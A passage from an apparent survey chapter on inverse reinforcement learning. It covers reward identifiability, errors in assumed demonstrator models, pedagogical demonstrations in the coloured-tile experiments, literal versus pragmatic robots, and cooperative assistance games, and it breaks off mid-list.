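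The other change is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a road is clear half the time and jammed the other half. Adding 10 points when it is clear and subtracting 10 when it is jammed doesn't change the road's expected reward or how often the driver takes it.

Neither change matters if the machine stays in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate proved that, with unlimited data and the right planner, any reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. An optimal demonstrator reveals less, because its behaviour fits any reward that makes the same actions best in every state, as in the two-lane example.

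The ambiguity becomes serious when conditions change. Suppose the city retimes its traffic lights and the road is now clear 60% of the time. The extra rewards no longer cancel, and the road gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. With extra rewards of 1,000 points instead of 10, it would gain 200. The old behaviour is consistent with extra rewards of any size, so even a tiny change in traffic could produce a large error.

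Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in exactly the opposite order. They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some rewards that fit the old behaviour differ from each other by 1. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

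These are worst cases. Villin and colleagues show that rewards learned in varied environments can transfer well on average, and an algorithm biased towards small rewards is unlikely to infer a 1,000-point bonus for a clear road. However, Skalse and Abate report that accounting for which rewards an algorithm is likely to choose leaves most of their analysis unchanged.

### Small errors in the assumed planner

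Some mistakes about the planner do no harm. An observer who assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator will, with unlimited data, recover the right reward multiplied by a constant. In the grid example a wrong β distorted the observer's confidence, but there the observer was comparing two fixed rewards and couldn't rescale them. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that always preserves the ranking of policies:

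| Assumed demonstrator | What unlimited data reveal in the same environment | Harmless errors |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies | A wrong β |
| Soft-optimal | The ranking of all policies | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Optimal | Which policies are best | None |

The Boltzmann model works for a wider range of demonstrators if the machine only needs the best policy for the same environment. The model will find that policy from any demonstrator who tries every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often.

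Errors about the discount factor are much more dangerous. Suppose the observer of the bridge commuter assumes a factor of 0.9, but the driver's is really 0.95. The observer discounts the 10-point penalty for leaving to 9 points, which cancels the 9 points for arriving. For this driver the penalty counts as 9.5, so crossing the bridge loses half a point overall. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, the loss would be 500 points. Skalse and Abate proved that, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer to the true one than half the maximum distance. That is a problem because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily, and much behavioural research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate.

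Small errors in the observed policy can also mislead an observer, especially when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. With β at 1, a driver who prefers the avenue by 0.01 will take it 50.25% of the time. An observer who estimates 49.75% will infer the opposite preference. This problem is less worrying than the discount result, because Skalse and Abate's proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice.

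In experiments, a wrong model of the demonstrator often makes no difference, but occasionally it matters a great deal. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied a robot that is wrong about which options a person considered. For example, a shopper might buy an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also considered a cheaper, larger bag will infer that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts.

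Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of this error, with 24 trials of each. The median loss was zero for every kind, so the error often left the robot's behaviour no worse. In a separate test, reaching a square marked as the goal was worth 2 points, but a route that avoided lava and never reached the goal was better. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot treated the lava-free route as one the person had considered and rejected, and its behaviour scored 0.67 points worse than if it had been given the person's real options.

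A bias can even help an observer infer what someone wants, if the observer knows about it. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both whichever is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer, while an over-optimistic person heads for the larger one. According to Skalse and Abate's summary of the paper's experiments, wrong models of such biases can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the models improve.

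### More environments and more demonstrators

When the planner is known, observing the same person in several environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. An observer who watches the commuter before and after the city retimes the lights can tell whether the driver gains or loses 10 points depending on the traffic, because those points have no effect on behaviour before the change but make the road more attractive afterwards. The observer still can't resolve anything that doesn't vary between the two environments, and can't distinguish a rational commuter from an anti-rational one in any number of environments.

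To account for how good each of several demonstrators is, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require an upper limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible reward. They keep every reward function for which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. These functions form the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the observed behaviour and the assumptions.

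Suppose the rewards for taking the avenue, the back streets and the ring road are non-negative and add up to 1. One driver always takes the avenue and gets at most 0.1 less than the best route would give. The back streets could then be worth up to 0.55, with the avenue at 0.45 and the ring road at zero. A second driver always takes the ring road and also gets at most 0.1 less than the best route would give. The back streets can now be worth at most 0.4, with the other two routes at 0.3 each. Each additional driver either shrinks the set of possible rewards or leaves it unchanged.

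Kim and colleagues proved that this can work even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided the demonstrators are varied enough that any seriously wrong reward would make at least one of them exceed their limit. They also constructed cases in which their error bound can be made arbitrarily small, but maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods still make a substantial error. Their experiments in grid worlds and in fine-tuning language models were consistent with the theory.

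The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. An anti-rational driver would lose as much as possible, so a tight limit rules one out by assumption. A limit that is too tight can permanently exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes very little. Even with correct limits, a reward that values all three routes equally always remains in the set, much like the zero reward in Ng and Russell's method. Data from more drivers can't supply the limits, because setting them requires knowing how well the drivers are doing before knowing what they want.

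### Learning the biases from data

Another approach is to learn how the demonstrator plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, did this with a differentiable planner, a planning program that a computer can gradually adjust to fit data. This sometimes recovered the reward better than assuming the wrong bias did. But a differentiable planner only approximates exact planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy by far more than learning the planner improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need to combine flexible learning with known facts about human biases.

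Better planning software could reduce the approximation error, but it wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two ways researchers have supplied them. The machine can start from a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour, assuming that the true planner is similar. Or it can learn the planner from tasks with known rewards, then apply it to tasks with unknown rewards. The second method is more informative, but someone has to state the rewards for the training tasks, and it fails if people have different biases in the new tasks.

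### Reporting every reward that fits

An observer could also report the whole feasible reward set instead of choosing one reward. This preserves the ambiguity, but a machine acting in a new environment still needs a single policy. Lazzati and Metelli group the existing ways of choosing one into three types. Best-case methods plan for an arbitrary reward from the set, with no guarantee that it is right. Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss, which can make them very conservative. Average-case methods weight the rewards and minimise the expected loss.

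Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging the rewards in the feasible set, but found a flaw in the usual method, which gives every reward within fixed limits the same weight. Suppose one road leads to a junction with two onward routes and another leads to a place with only one. With rewards drawn at random from the same range, the road to the junction is more likely to be best, because the driver can pick the better of two routes. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer therefore already considers that road the more likely choice. They instead choose weights that make every policy equally likely beforehand, and derive a formula for the resulting average reward.

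This removes an accidental bias, but the method still needs a known planner. If the planner could be anything, the set would contain every reward and its negative. Weighted equally, they would average to zero, and the machine would have no basis for choosing what to do.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

An observer may only want to predict what the agent will do next, without needing to know its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer can do this for an AI system under generous assumptions. The observer can see how well each decision turns out by the system's own standard of success. The system chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best, and that model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The only unknown is what the model predicts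 for other environments.

Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Among them, treatment A succeeds half the time and treatment B always succeeds. The system will now treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond in that condition, so the system's internal model could predict anything from universal failure to universal success for them:

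| Treatment | Successes known from training | Lowest possible prediction for everyone | Highest possible prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% of all patients | 20% | 80% |
| B | 40% of all patients | 40% | 100% |

The ranges overlap, so an observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose, even though B's overall success rate in training was 60% and A's was 40%. Two systems could behave identically throughout training and then choose different treatments, without either having changed its goal.

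Behaviour can still rule some decisions out. Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can exclude a decision in a new situation exactly when the lowest possible prediction for some other decision is above the highest possible prediction for this one. Excluding decisions becomes easier the more often the new conditions occurred in training. In the medical example, if more than two thirds of the training patients had good blood pressure, and the success rates among them were the same, the observer could be certain that the system would choose B.

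## Showing and doing: the coloured-tile experiments

A demonstrator who wants to be understood can remove much of this ambiguity by choosing what to show. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes two linked problems. The teacher picks the examples that help the learner most, and the learner works out what the teacher means, knowing that the teacher is trying to help. Later researchers applied this idea to demonstrations and tested it on people crossing a grid of coloured tiles. The same data then made it possible to test what happens when a machine is built to learn from a teacher but observes someone who is just doing the task.

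### The teacher's formula

Suppose a teacher wants to convey a hypothesis h by showing some data d. Shafto and colleagues' teacher chooses according to

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The more strongly an example would make the learner believe h, the more often the teacher picks it. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit h. At α = 1, the teacher is twice as likely to pick an example that would leave the learner twice as confident in h. As α grows, the teacher comes closer to always picking the best example available.

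Ho and colleagues illustrate the formula with even numbers. The sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are both true examples, and random draws from the even numbers are equally likely to produce either. But suppose a learner assumes random draws and starts with three equally likely concepts: the even numbers up to 1,000, all whole numbers up to 1,000, and the number 2 alone. The set 2, 18, 202 rules out the number 2 alone and is eight times as likely under "even numbers" as under "whole numbers", so the learner gives "even numbers" a probability of 8/9. After 2, 2, 2, the learner is almost certain that the concept is the number 2 alone, and gives "even numbers" a probability below one in 100 million.

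A teacher who knew exactly how the learner reasons should always pick the best example. Shafto and colleagues argue that softer choices are more robust when the teacher might be wrong about the learner, because they don't rely only on the example that is best for the imagined learner. They set α to 1 throughout.

The learner applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's choices:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

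Each of the two formulas depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what a learner would infer, work out what a teacher would then choose for that learner, and repeat until nothing changes. There can be several solutions, and the starting point determines which one this procedure reaches. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people end up close to the result, not that they go through these rounds in their heads.

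### Rectangles, lines and causes

Shafto and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about both teachers and learners, using three kinds of concept. Participants had no live partner, so teachers chose examples for an imagined learner, and learners were told where their examples came from.

The first concept was a rectangle on a board, and 73 students took part. If a teacher may mark two points inside the rectangle, the best places are opposite corners, because a learner who expects this can draw the tightest rectangle around them. Adjusted for area, 87% of the teachers' inside points were in corners, and 97% of their outside points were in the band closest to the rectangle. Learners drew rectangles with the two inside points near the corners when they believed a teacher had chosen the points, but not when they had picked the points themselves.

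The second concept was a range of line lengths. Of 28 students who chose three lines to teach with, nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long, as the theory predicted. Another 84 people saw three lines and judged which other lines belonged with them. Some saw lines that a teacher had chosen and others saw random ones, and Shafto and colleagues separately varied what they told people about where the lines came from. People accepted a narrower range of lengths when they believed a teacher had chosen the lines. The narrowest judgements came from people who saw random lines and wrongly believed that a teacher had picked them. A random draw often misses the extremes, so a learner who trusts that a teacher included them tends to infer too small a range.

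In the third experiment, 86 students worked with sets of three variables that could activate one another. Teachers chose two variables to activate so that a learner could see which caused which. For each of the three causal structures, their choices correlated with the theory's predictions at 0.94 or higher.

The theory predicted learners' behaviour less reliably than teachers'. In the causal experiment, people who had first played the teacher showed all four predicted effects when they became learners, while people who had only been learners showed two. The rectangle experiment had a similar gap. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples go with which concept and don't have to work this out again. If so, people may choose informative examples readily but need practice to interpret them as the theory predicts. The concepts were also far simpler than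 most of what people teach, and participants knew in advance what kinds of answer were possible.

### From examples to demonstrations

Ho and colleagues replaced the hypothesis with a reward function and the example with a path through an environment:

P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_observing(R | path)^α

Here P_observing is the posterior of an ordinary IRL observer, who assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The reasoning stops after one round, so the teacher plans for a literal observer rather than for one who expects to be taught. Ho and colleagues call the model pedagogical inverse reinforcement learning. Their algorithm has four steps:

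1. For each candidate reward, compute the action values and the Boltzmann policy of someone who is just doing the task.
2. List the paths, up to a maximum length, whose probability under at least one of those policies exceeds a minimum.
3. Use Bayes' rule to find how strongly each path would make the observer believe each reward.
4. Raise the observer's belief in the true reward to the power α, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

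In the three-by-three grid, the observer was 71% sure of A after seeing the path that went right then up, and 81% sure after seeing the path that went up then right. If those were the only two paths, a teacher would choose the second path 53% of the time with α = 1, 77% with α = 10, and 92% with α = 20.

The formula has no term for the penalties a demonstrator incurs along a path. When extra steps incur only small penalties, it can therefore favour "looping", in which the demonstrator goes back to repeat a highly informative move.

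In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group received a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the "showing" group for how well a partner would do after watching them. Ho and colleagues counted how often people entered a goal from the side that best distinguished it from the others. For two of the goals, with three trials each, the showing group did so 1.82 times on average and the doing group 1.05 times (p < 0.001). The model predicted no difference for the third goal, in the corner, but the showing group changed direction more often on the way to it. Ho and colleagues think this group may have been trying to signal that they were heading straight there.

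### Detours over safe tiles

Watching someone reach a goal more or less reveals what the goal is, so Ho and colleagues' second experiment used rewards that a single efficient path would leave unclear. People crossed a grid to a yellow square worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. After practising with all eight, 58 people crossed the grid once for each, knowing which colours were safe and earning two cents per point. Half simply played. The other half were also told that someone who couldn't see the points would watch their path and use it to cross a different grid, and that this person's winnings would be added to their own.

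| Measure | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of moves on coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were showing more often crossed several safe colours when one would have done, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe colours (p < 0.01 for each difference). They won as many points as people who were only doing the task (p = 0.80), partly because a detour over safe tiles loses no points on this grid. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much people would sacrifice to teach.

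Reviewers of Ho and colleagues' draft suggested a simpler explanation, that people might just behave more randomly when they teach. In the final version, Ho and colleagues gave the standard planning model whatever level of randomness best fitted the paths. The pedagogical model still fitted the showing paths better, while the standard model fitted the doing paths better.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, an off-the-shelf learning algorithm that the theory had not assumed. Instead of choosing among eight rewards, it searches a continuous range of feature weights for the ones that make the behaviour most probable. Overall, it learned weights closer to the true ones from showing than from doing, whether the paths came from people or from the models. They did not report a statistical test of this difference. They also prevented the algorithm from giving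 coloured tiles positive rewards. Without that constraint, a literal learner might take repeated trips over an orange tile to mean that orange is valuable rather than merely safe.

### New people watch the same demonstrations

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, revised the model so that the demonstrator also cares about the points. At each step the demonstrator receives

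task reward + κ × (rise in the observer's belief in the true reward)

and plans ahead for the total. κ sets how much teaching matters relative to doing the task. The demonstrator now has to keep track of the observer's belief as well as their own position, so crossing the same tile twice can make sense if the observer isn't yet convinced.

Ho and colleagues had to choose the learner model carefully to generate paths that looked like people's. They used a temperature of 0.08 to simulate someone just doing the task, so that person almost never takes a step that needlessly loses two points. But their simulated teacher imagined an observer who assumes a temperature of 3 and therefore expects a step that loses two points to be about half as likely as a safe one. For this observer, a single step on a safe tile is weak evidence, so the teacher has a reason to repeat it. The human teachers may also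 have imagined an observer who learns this slowly, or they may have looped for a reason the model leaves out.

Ho and colleagues then showed the 464 recorded paths to new people, who judged whether each colour was safe. Some were told that the demonstrator knew about them and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Seeing a path from someone who had been showing raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.5, while being told that the demonstrator was trying to teach raised them by a factor of only about 1.14.

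The journal version, *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), tested whether those two effects depended on each other and found no sign that they did (p = 0.52). People who wrongly believed they were watching a teacher did not do measurably worse, unlike the people who misjudged the range of line lengths. Ho and colleagues also gave the paths people had taken to three simulated observers: a literal one, a pragmatic one that assumed the demonstrator was teaching, and one that was unsure and tried to infer whether the demonstrator was teaching. All three learned more from showing than from doing.

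### When the robot is wrong about the person

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is wise to build robots that expect people to teach them when the robot can't tell whether a person is teaching. They distinguish a literal person, who just does the task, from a pedagogic one, who acts to inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

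In one illustration, a robot watches someone walk to a destination. Pavement is always allowed, and the robot has to infer only whether grass is too. Suppose grass is as likely to be allowed as not, and a grass route and a pavement route are equally good. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass. If grass is not allowed, both take the pavement.

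Both robots become certain that grass is allowed when they see someone walk on it. When they see someone on the pavement, the literal robot lowers the probability to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third. The pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, since a teacher would have used the grass if they could. We can score each robot by the squared difference between its probability that grass is allowed and the truth, counted as 1 or 0:

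| Robot | Person | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 0.25 |

A robot that ignored the person and stayed at 50% would also have an average error of 0.25. By this measure, a pragmatic robot does no better by learning from a literal person, because its confident mistakes cancel out what it gets right.

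Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs always come in this order, apart from ties, in any game where the person and robot share a payoff. Call the literal person H₀ and the pedagogic person H₁, the literal robot R₀ and the pragmatic robot R₁, and let U be the payoff. Each robot does as well as any robot could with the person it assumes. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. Then:

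- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is a best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ is an improvement on H₀ for someone facing R₀.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is a best response to H₀.

The proof shows that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal person. It assumes only that the pedagogic person improves on literal behaviour, not that they are optimal.

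That doesn't settle which robot to build, because a designer can't choose the person. The better choice depends on how much error the wrong robot adds with each kind of person, and how common each kind is. In the table, the wrong robot adds 0.06 to the error with a pedagogic person and 0.08 with a literal one, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than 60% of people are pedagogic.

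With a different payoff, the other mismatch between robot and person can lose more points. Suppose a short cut across the grass gains the robot 3 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't. The literal robot always takes the short cut, since a one-third chance of gaining 3 outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1. The pragmatic robot takes it only after seeing someone walk on the grass. With a pedagogic person, the pragmatic robot averages 1.5 points and the literal robot 1. With a literal person, the pragmatic robot averages 0.75 and the literal robot 1. These results agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking, but now using the literal robot with a pedagogic person loses 0.5 points, while using the pragmatic robot with a literal person loses only 0.25. The pragmatic robot is better as long as more than a third of people teach.

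### The pragmatic robot and real teachers

Milli and Dragan used the tile data to test how well the robots learned from real people. They kept the 2018 model and its settings, and counted how often each robot's best guess among the eight reward functions was correct. As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did better with people who were showing than the pragmatic robot did with people who were just playing.

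But with people who were showing, where the pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one. The problem was therefore that real teachers differed from the model.

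Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the showing group weren't teaching much. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were supposed to be showing. In a simulation where demonstrators followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

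They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two ways of acting from one step to the next. An equal mixture was the best single description of the group. If everyone had mixed the two equally, the pragmatic robot would have been right 97% of the time. When the simulated people differed from one another as much as the real ones appeared to, it was right 90% of the time. So variation between people lowered the robot's accuracy more than the average person's being only half pedagogic.

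Variation explains only part of the result, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have outperformed the literal one. People must have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more, but the data don't show what these were.

The size of the problem may also depend on how one measures success. Ho and colleagues (2020) gave the same human paths to simulated literal and pragmatic observers. They report the same general pattern as with human observers, for whom a pragmatic reading helped slightly. They scored the probability that an observer gave to the right answer for each colour, whereas Milli and Dragan scored a single guess about all three colours. The settings of the models may have differed too. The safest interpretation is that expecting a teacher brought little benefit on these data and may have done some harm.

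### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan tested this with the mixture model, which predicted the teachers' actions far better than either pure model.

They explain how this can happen with a small example, which we can restate in terms of grass and pavement. Suppose a robot has records of nine walks, three on days when grass was allowed and six on days when it wasn't. Some people walked along the edge of the lawn, which could mean either. Two models agree about what people do when grass is allowed, taking the grass two thirds of the time and the edge one third, but differ about what people do when it isn't:

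| Route | Walks when allowed | Walks when not allowed | Model 1, not allowed | Model 2, not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Pavement | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine walks four times as probable as Model 2 does. But under Model 1 people are equally likely to take the edge in both cases, so a robot that starts at 50% stays there when it sees someone on the edge. Under Model 2, the robot gives a probability of two thirds to "not allowed", which was true for two of the three people on the edge. For those three people, the probabilities each robot gives to the truth multiply to 0.125 under Model 1 and 0.148 under Model 2, so Model 2 gives better inferences even though it predicts people less well.

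Model 2 does better because its mistake happens to offset the robot's mistake of assuming at the start that both possibilities were equally likely. Grass was off limits on six of the nine walks. If the robot had started from the right odds, Model 1 would have done exactly as well as Model 2. In the tile task every reward came up equally often, so the starting odds weren't the problem there. But a model can also score better by predicting details that don't depend on the reward, such as which side of the grid people prefer. Only differences in behaviour between rewards help the robot infer which reward is true.

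The theory's account of teachers generalised better than its account of learners. Ho and colleagues' model assumes an observer who interprets demonstrations literally and considers eight possible rewards, but demonstrations made to teach also helped other learners, namely an off-the-shelf IRL algorithm and human observers. Assuming that the person is teaching helped machines learn from simulated teachers, but it did no better than literal interpretation with real teachers in Milli and Dragan's test.

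This evidence comes from one small grid, though, and all four tile studies rely on the same 58 demonstrators. It shows that one model of teaching, with settings chosen because the simulated paths looked lifelike, was too inaccurate to rely on, but not that pragmatic robots fail in general. It also doesn't show that what a learner inferred would help it in a new environment. The people who were showing expected their partners to cross a different grid, but Ho and colleagues paid them as if the partners had played as well as possible, and the tests of learning measured beliefs about the colours.

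Milli and Dragan conclude that designers might do better to build simpler robots that people find easy to teach than robots that assume they are being taught. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) disagree. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, they argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

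## Assistance games: a teacher and a learner who expect each other

The pragmatic robot in the tile experiments expected a teacher who was preparing lessons for a literal robot, so neither was planning for the partner they actually had. An assistance game puts the person and the robot in a single game, where each can take the other's plans into account. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game as follows:

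- A person and a robot act in the same environment and see each other's actions.
- The reward depends on a parameter θ, such as which meal the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot has only a prior over its possible values, and both players know that prior.
- Both players receive the same reward, calculated from the true θ.

In an assistance game, the robot tries to satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them as its own. A robot that copied the reward it inferred from someone's morning routine might try to get coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game it tries to get coffee for the person. Teaching and learning earn no separate reward, and are worthwhile only because a better-informed robot gets more reward for the pair. This depends on the shared payoff, which a coach and a pupil may not have.

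In principle, the robot has to reason about what the person believes the robot believes, and so on without end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this regress by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before the person learns θ, the coordinator gives them a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup, and wait if you want a sandwich", and tells the robot what to do. The coordinator's task is then a single-agent planning problem in which θ is hidden, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that solving this problem gives the best possible pair of policies, and that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its own probabilities for θ.

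### Why an expert demonstration is not the best lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model learning from demonstrations as a game with two phases. The person and robot first take turns while the robot learns, and then the robot acts alone. If the person does the task as well as possible, the robot does best by using ordinary IRL and then planning for the average reward in its posterior. But if the robot does that, the person can often do better by demonstrating something other than the best way to do the task.

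In their example, a person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, plans for the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each item, they get 1.00, but the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The pair's total rises by about 4, even after subtracting the 0.02 the person gave up. By the same calculation, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

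Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a larger version on a grid. A demonstrator steered the robot from the middle of the map for the first half of the game, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of either three or ten features, each centred on a known place. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL. The expert demonstrator simply maximised reward, while the instructive one chose the path with the highest value of

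reward on the path − η × (distance between the path's features and the target features)²

The target features are those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true reward, and η sets how much teaching matters. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map, while the instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

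They tested both demonstrators on the same 500 random rewards for each number of features. The instructive demonstrator did better on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each): how much reward the robot later lost, how far its inferred reward was from the true one, and how differently people with those two rewards would behave. The instructive demonstrator was most effective when the robot expected a moderately careful demonstrator. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish the many rewards that share a best path.

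These demonstrators were programs that knew which algorithm the robot was running. Still, the result suggests that experienced users have a reason to break ordinary IRL's assumption that demonstrations show expert behaviour. A robot programmed with that assumption may interpret their demonstrations as mistakes.

### Solving for both players

The best pair of policies assumes a faultless person who has agreed on the rules with the robot in advance. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced that person with one who follows the Boltzmann rule:

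P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a; θ))

Here b is the robot's current belief about θ, and for simplicity the formula leaves out the robot's own action, which the person sees before choosing. The value Q takes into account how the person's action will change b and therefore how well the robot will help later. The robot updates b by Bayes' rule, using the same formula as the likelihood. This is circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the interpretation depends on the value. A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium is a solution in which the values and interpretations are consistent with each other, and Fisac and colleagues find one by working backwards from the end of the task.

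This assistance game adapts Shafto and colleagues' model of a teacher and a learner but changes the teacher's aim. Shafto's teacher wants the learner to believe the right thing, whereas the person in this game wants a good meal and teaches only when doing so improves it.

In one kitchen example, the person wants soup and the robot starts out believing that they want salad. At the second turn the person waits. A pragmatic robot infers soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. A literal robot sees exactly the same actions and fails to infer the recipe. With four recipes and no initial preference among them, the pairs prepared the right one this often:

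| Person's choices | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always optimal | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the person is very erratic, because the robot can't tell a deliberate signal from a mistake. The game can also have several equilibria. If the person has a red and a blue button, the robot could treat a press of the blue button as a request for the blue object or for the red one, and either convention works if both players follow it. Fisac and colleagues expect people to match each button to the object of the same colour, but their equations give that convention no advantage.

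### Making the game cheaper to solve

The coordinator's problem grows rapidly because it has to consider every rule it could give the person. With two ingredients, the person can prepare either one or wait. Six recipes therefore allow 3⁶ = 729 rules, or 2,187 combinations with the robot's three options, at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that almost all of this work is unnecessary. A plan for the robot already specifies how it would respond to each thing the person might do, so the planner can calculate the person's best action for each recipe directly and search only the robot's three options.

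With three recipes, the new method cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe problem in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works for people who make mistakes, provided that their choices depend on the values of their actions, as in the Boltzmann rule.

Malik and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs in a cooking task with three ingredients and four recipes. A faultless pedagogic person succeeded every time, both with a pragmatic robot and with a literal robot that expected faultless choices. A faultless literal person succeeded 74% of the time with the pragmatic robot and 70% with the literal one. The pragmatic robot's small lead must be chance, since the literal robot is by construction the best partner for that person. In this task, then, whether the person taught mattered much more than whether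 the robot expected teaching, which agrees with Milli and Dragan's ranking.

Malik and colleagues then ran a pilot with 12 people, who each cooked with both kinds of robot on a screen. The pragmatic robot did no better with two, three or four recipes but significantly better with five, and 10 of the 12 preferred it. This is more encouraging than the tile data. But the researchers told participants which robot expected to be taught, so the study doesn't show what happens when people have to guess.

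### What one move can tell a literal robot

Solving the whole game is still too slow for a robot to do while it works. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which a short calculation gives the exact answer. They build it from four imagined players, each planning for the one before:

1. H0 is a person who does the task as if alone.
2. R1 is a literal robot that assumes the person is H0.
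3. H2 is a pedagogic person who plans for R1.
4. R3 is a pragmatic robot that assumes the person is H2.

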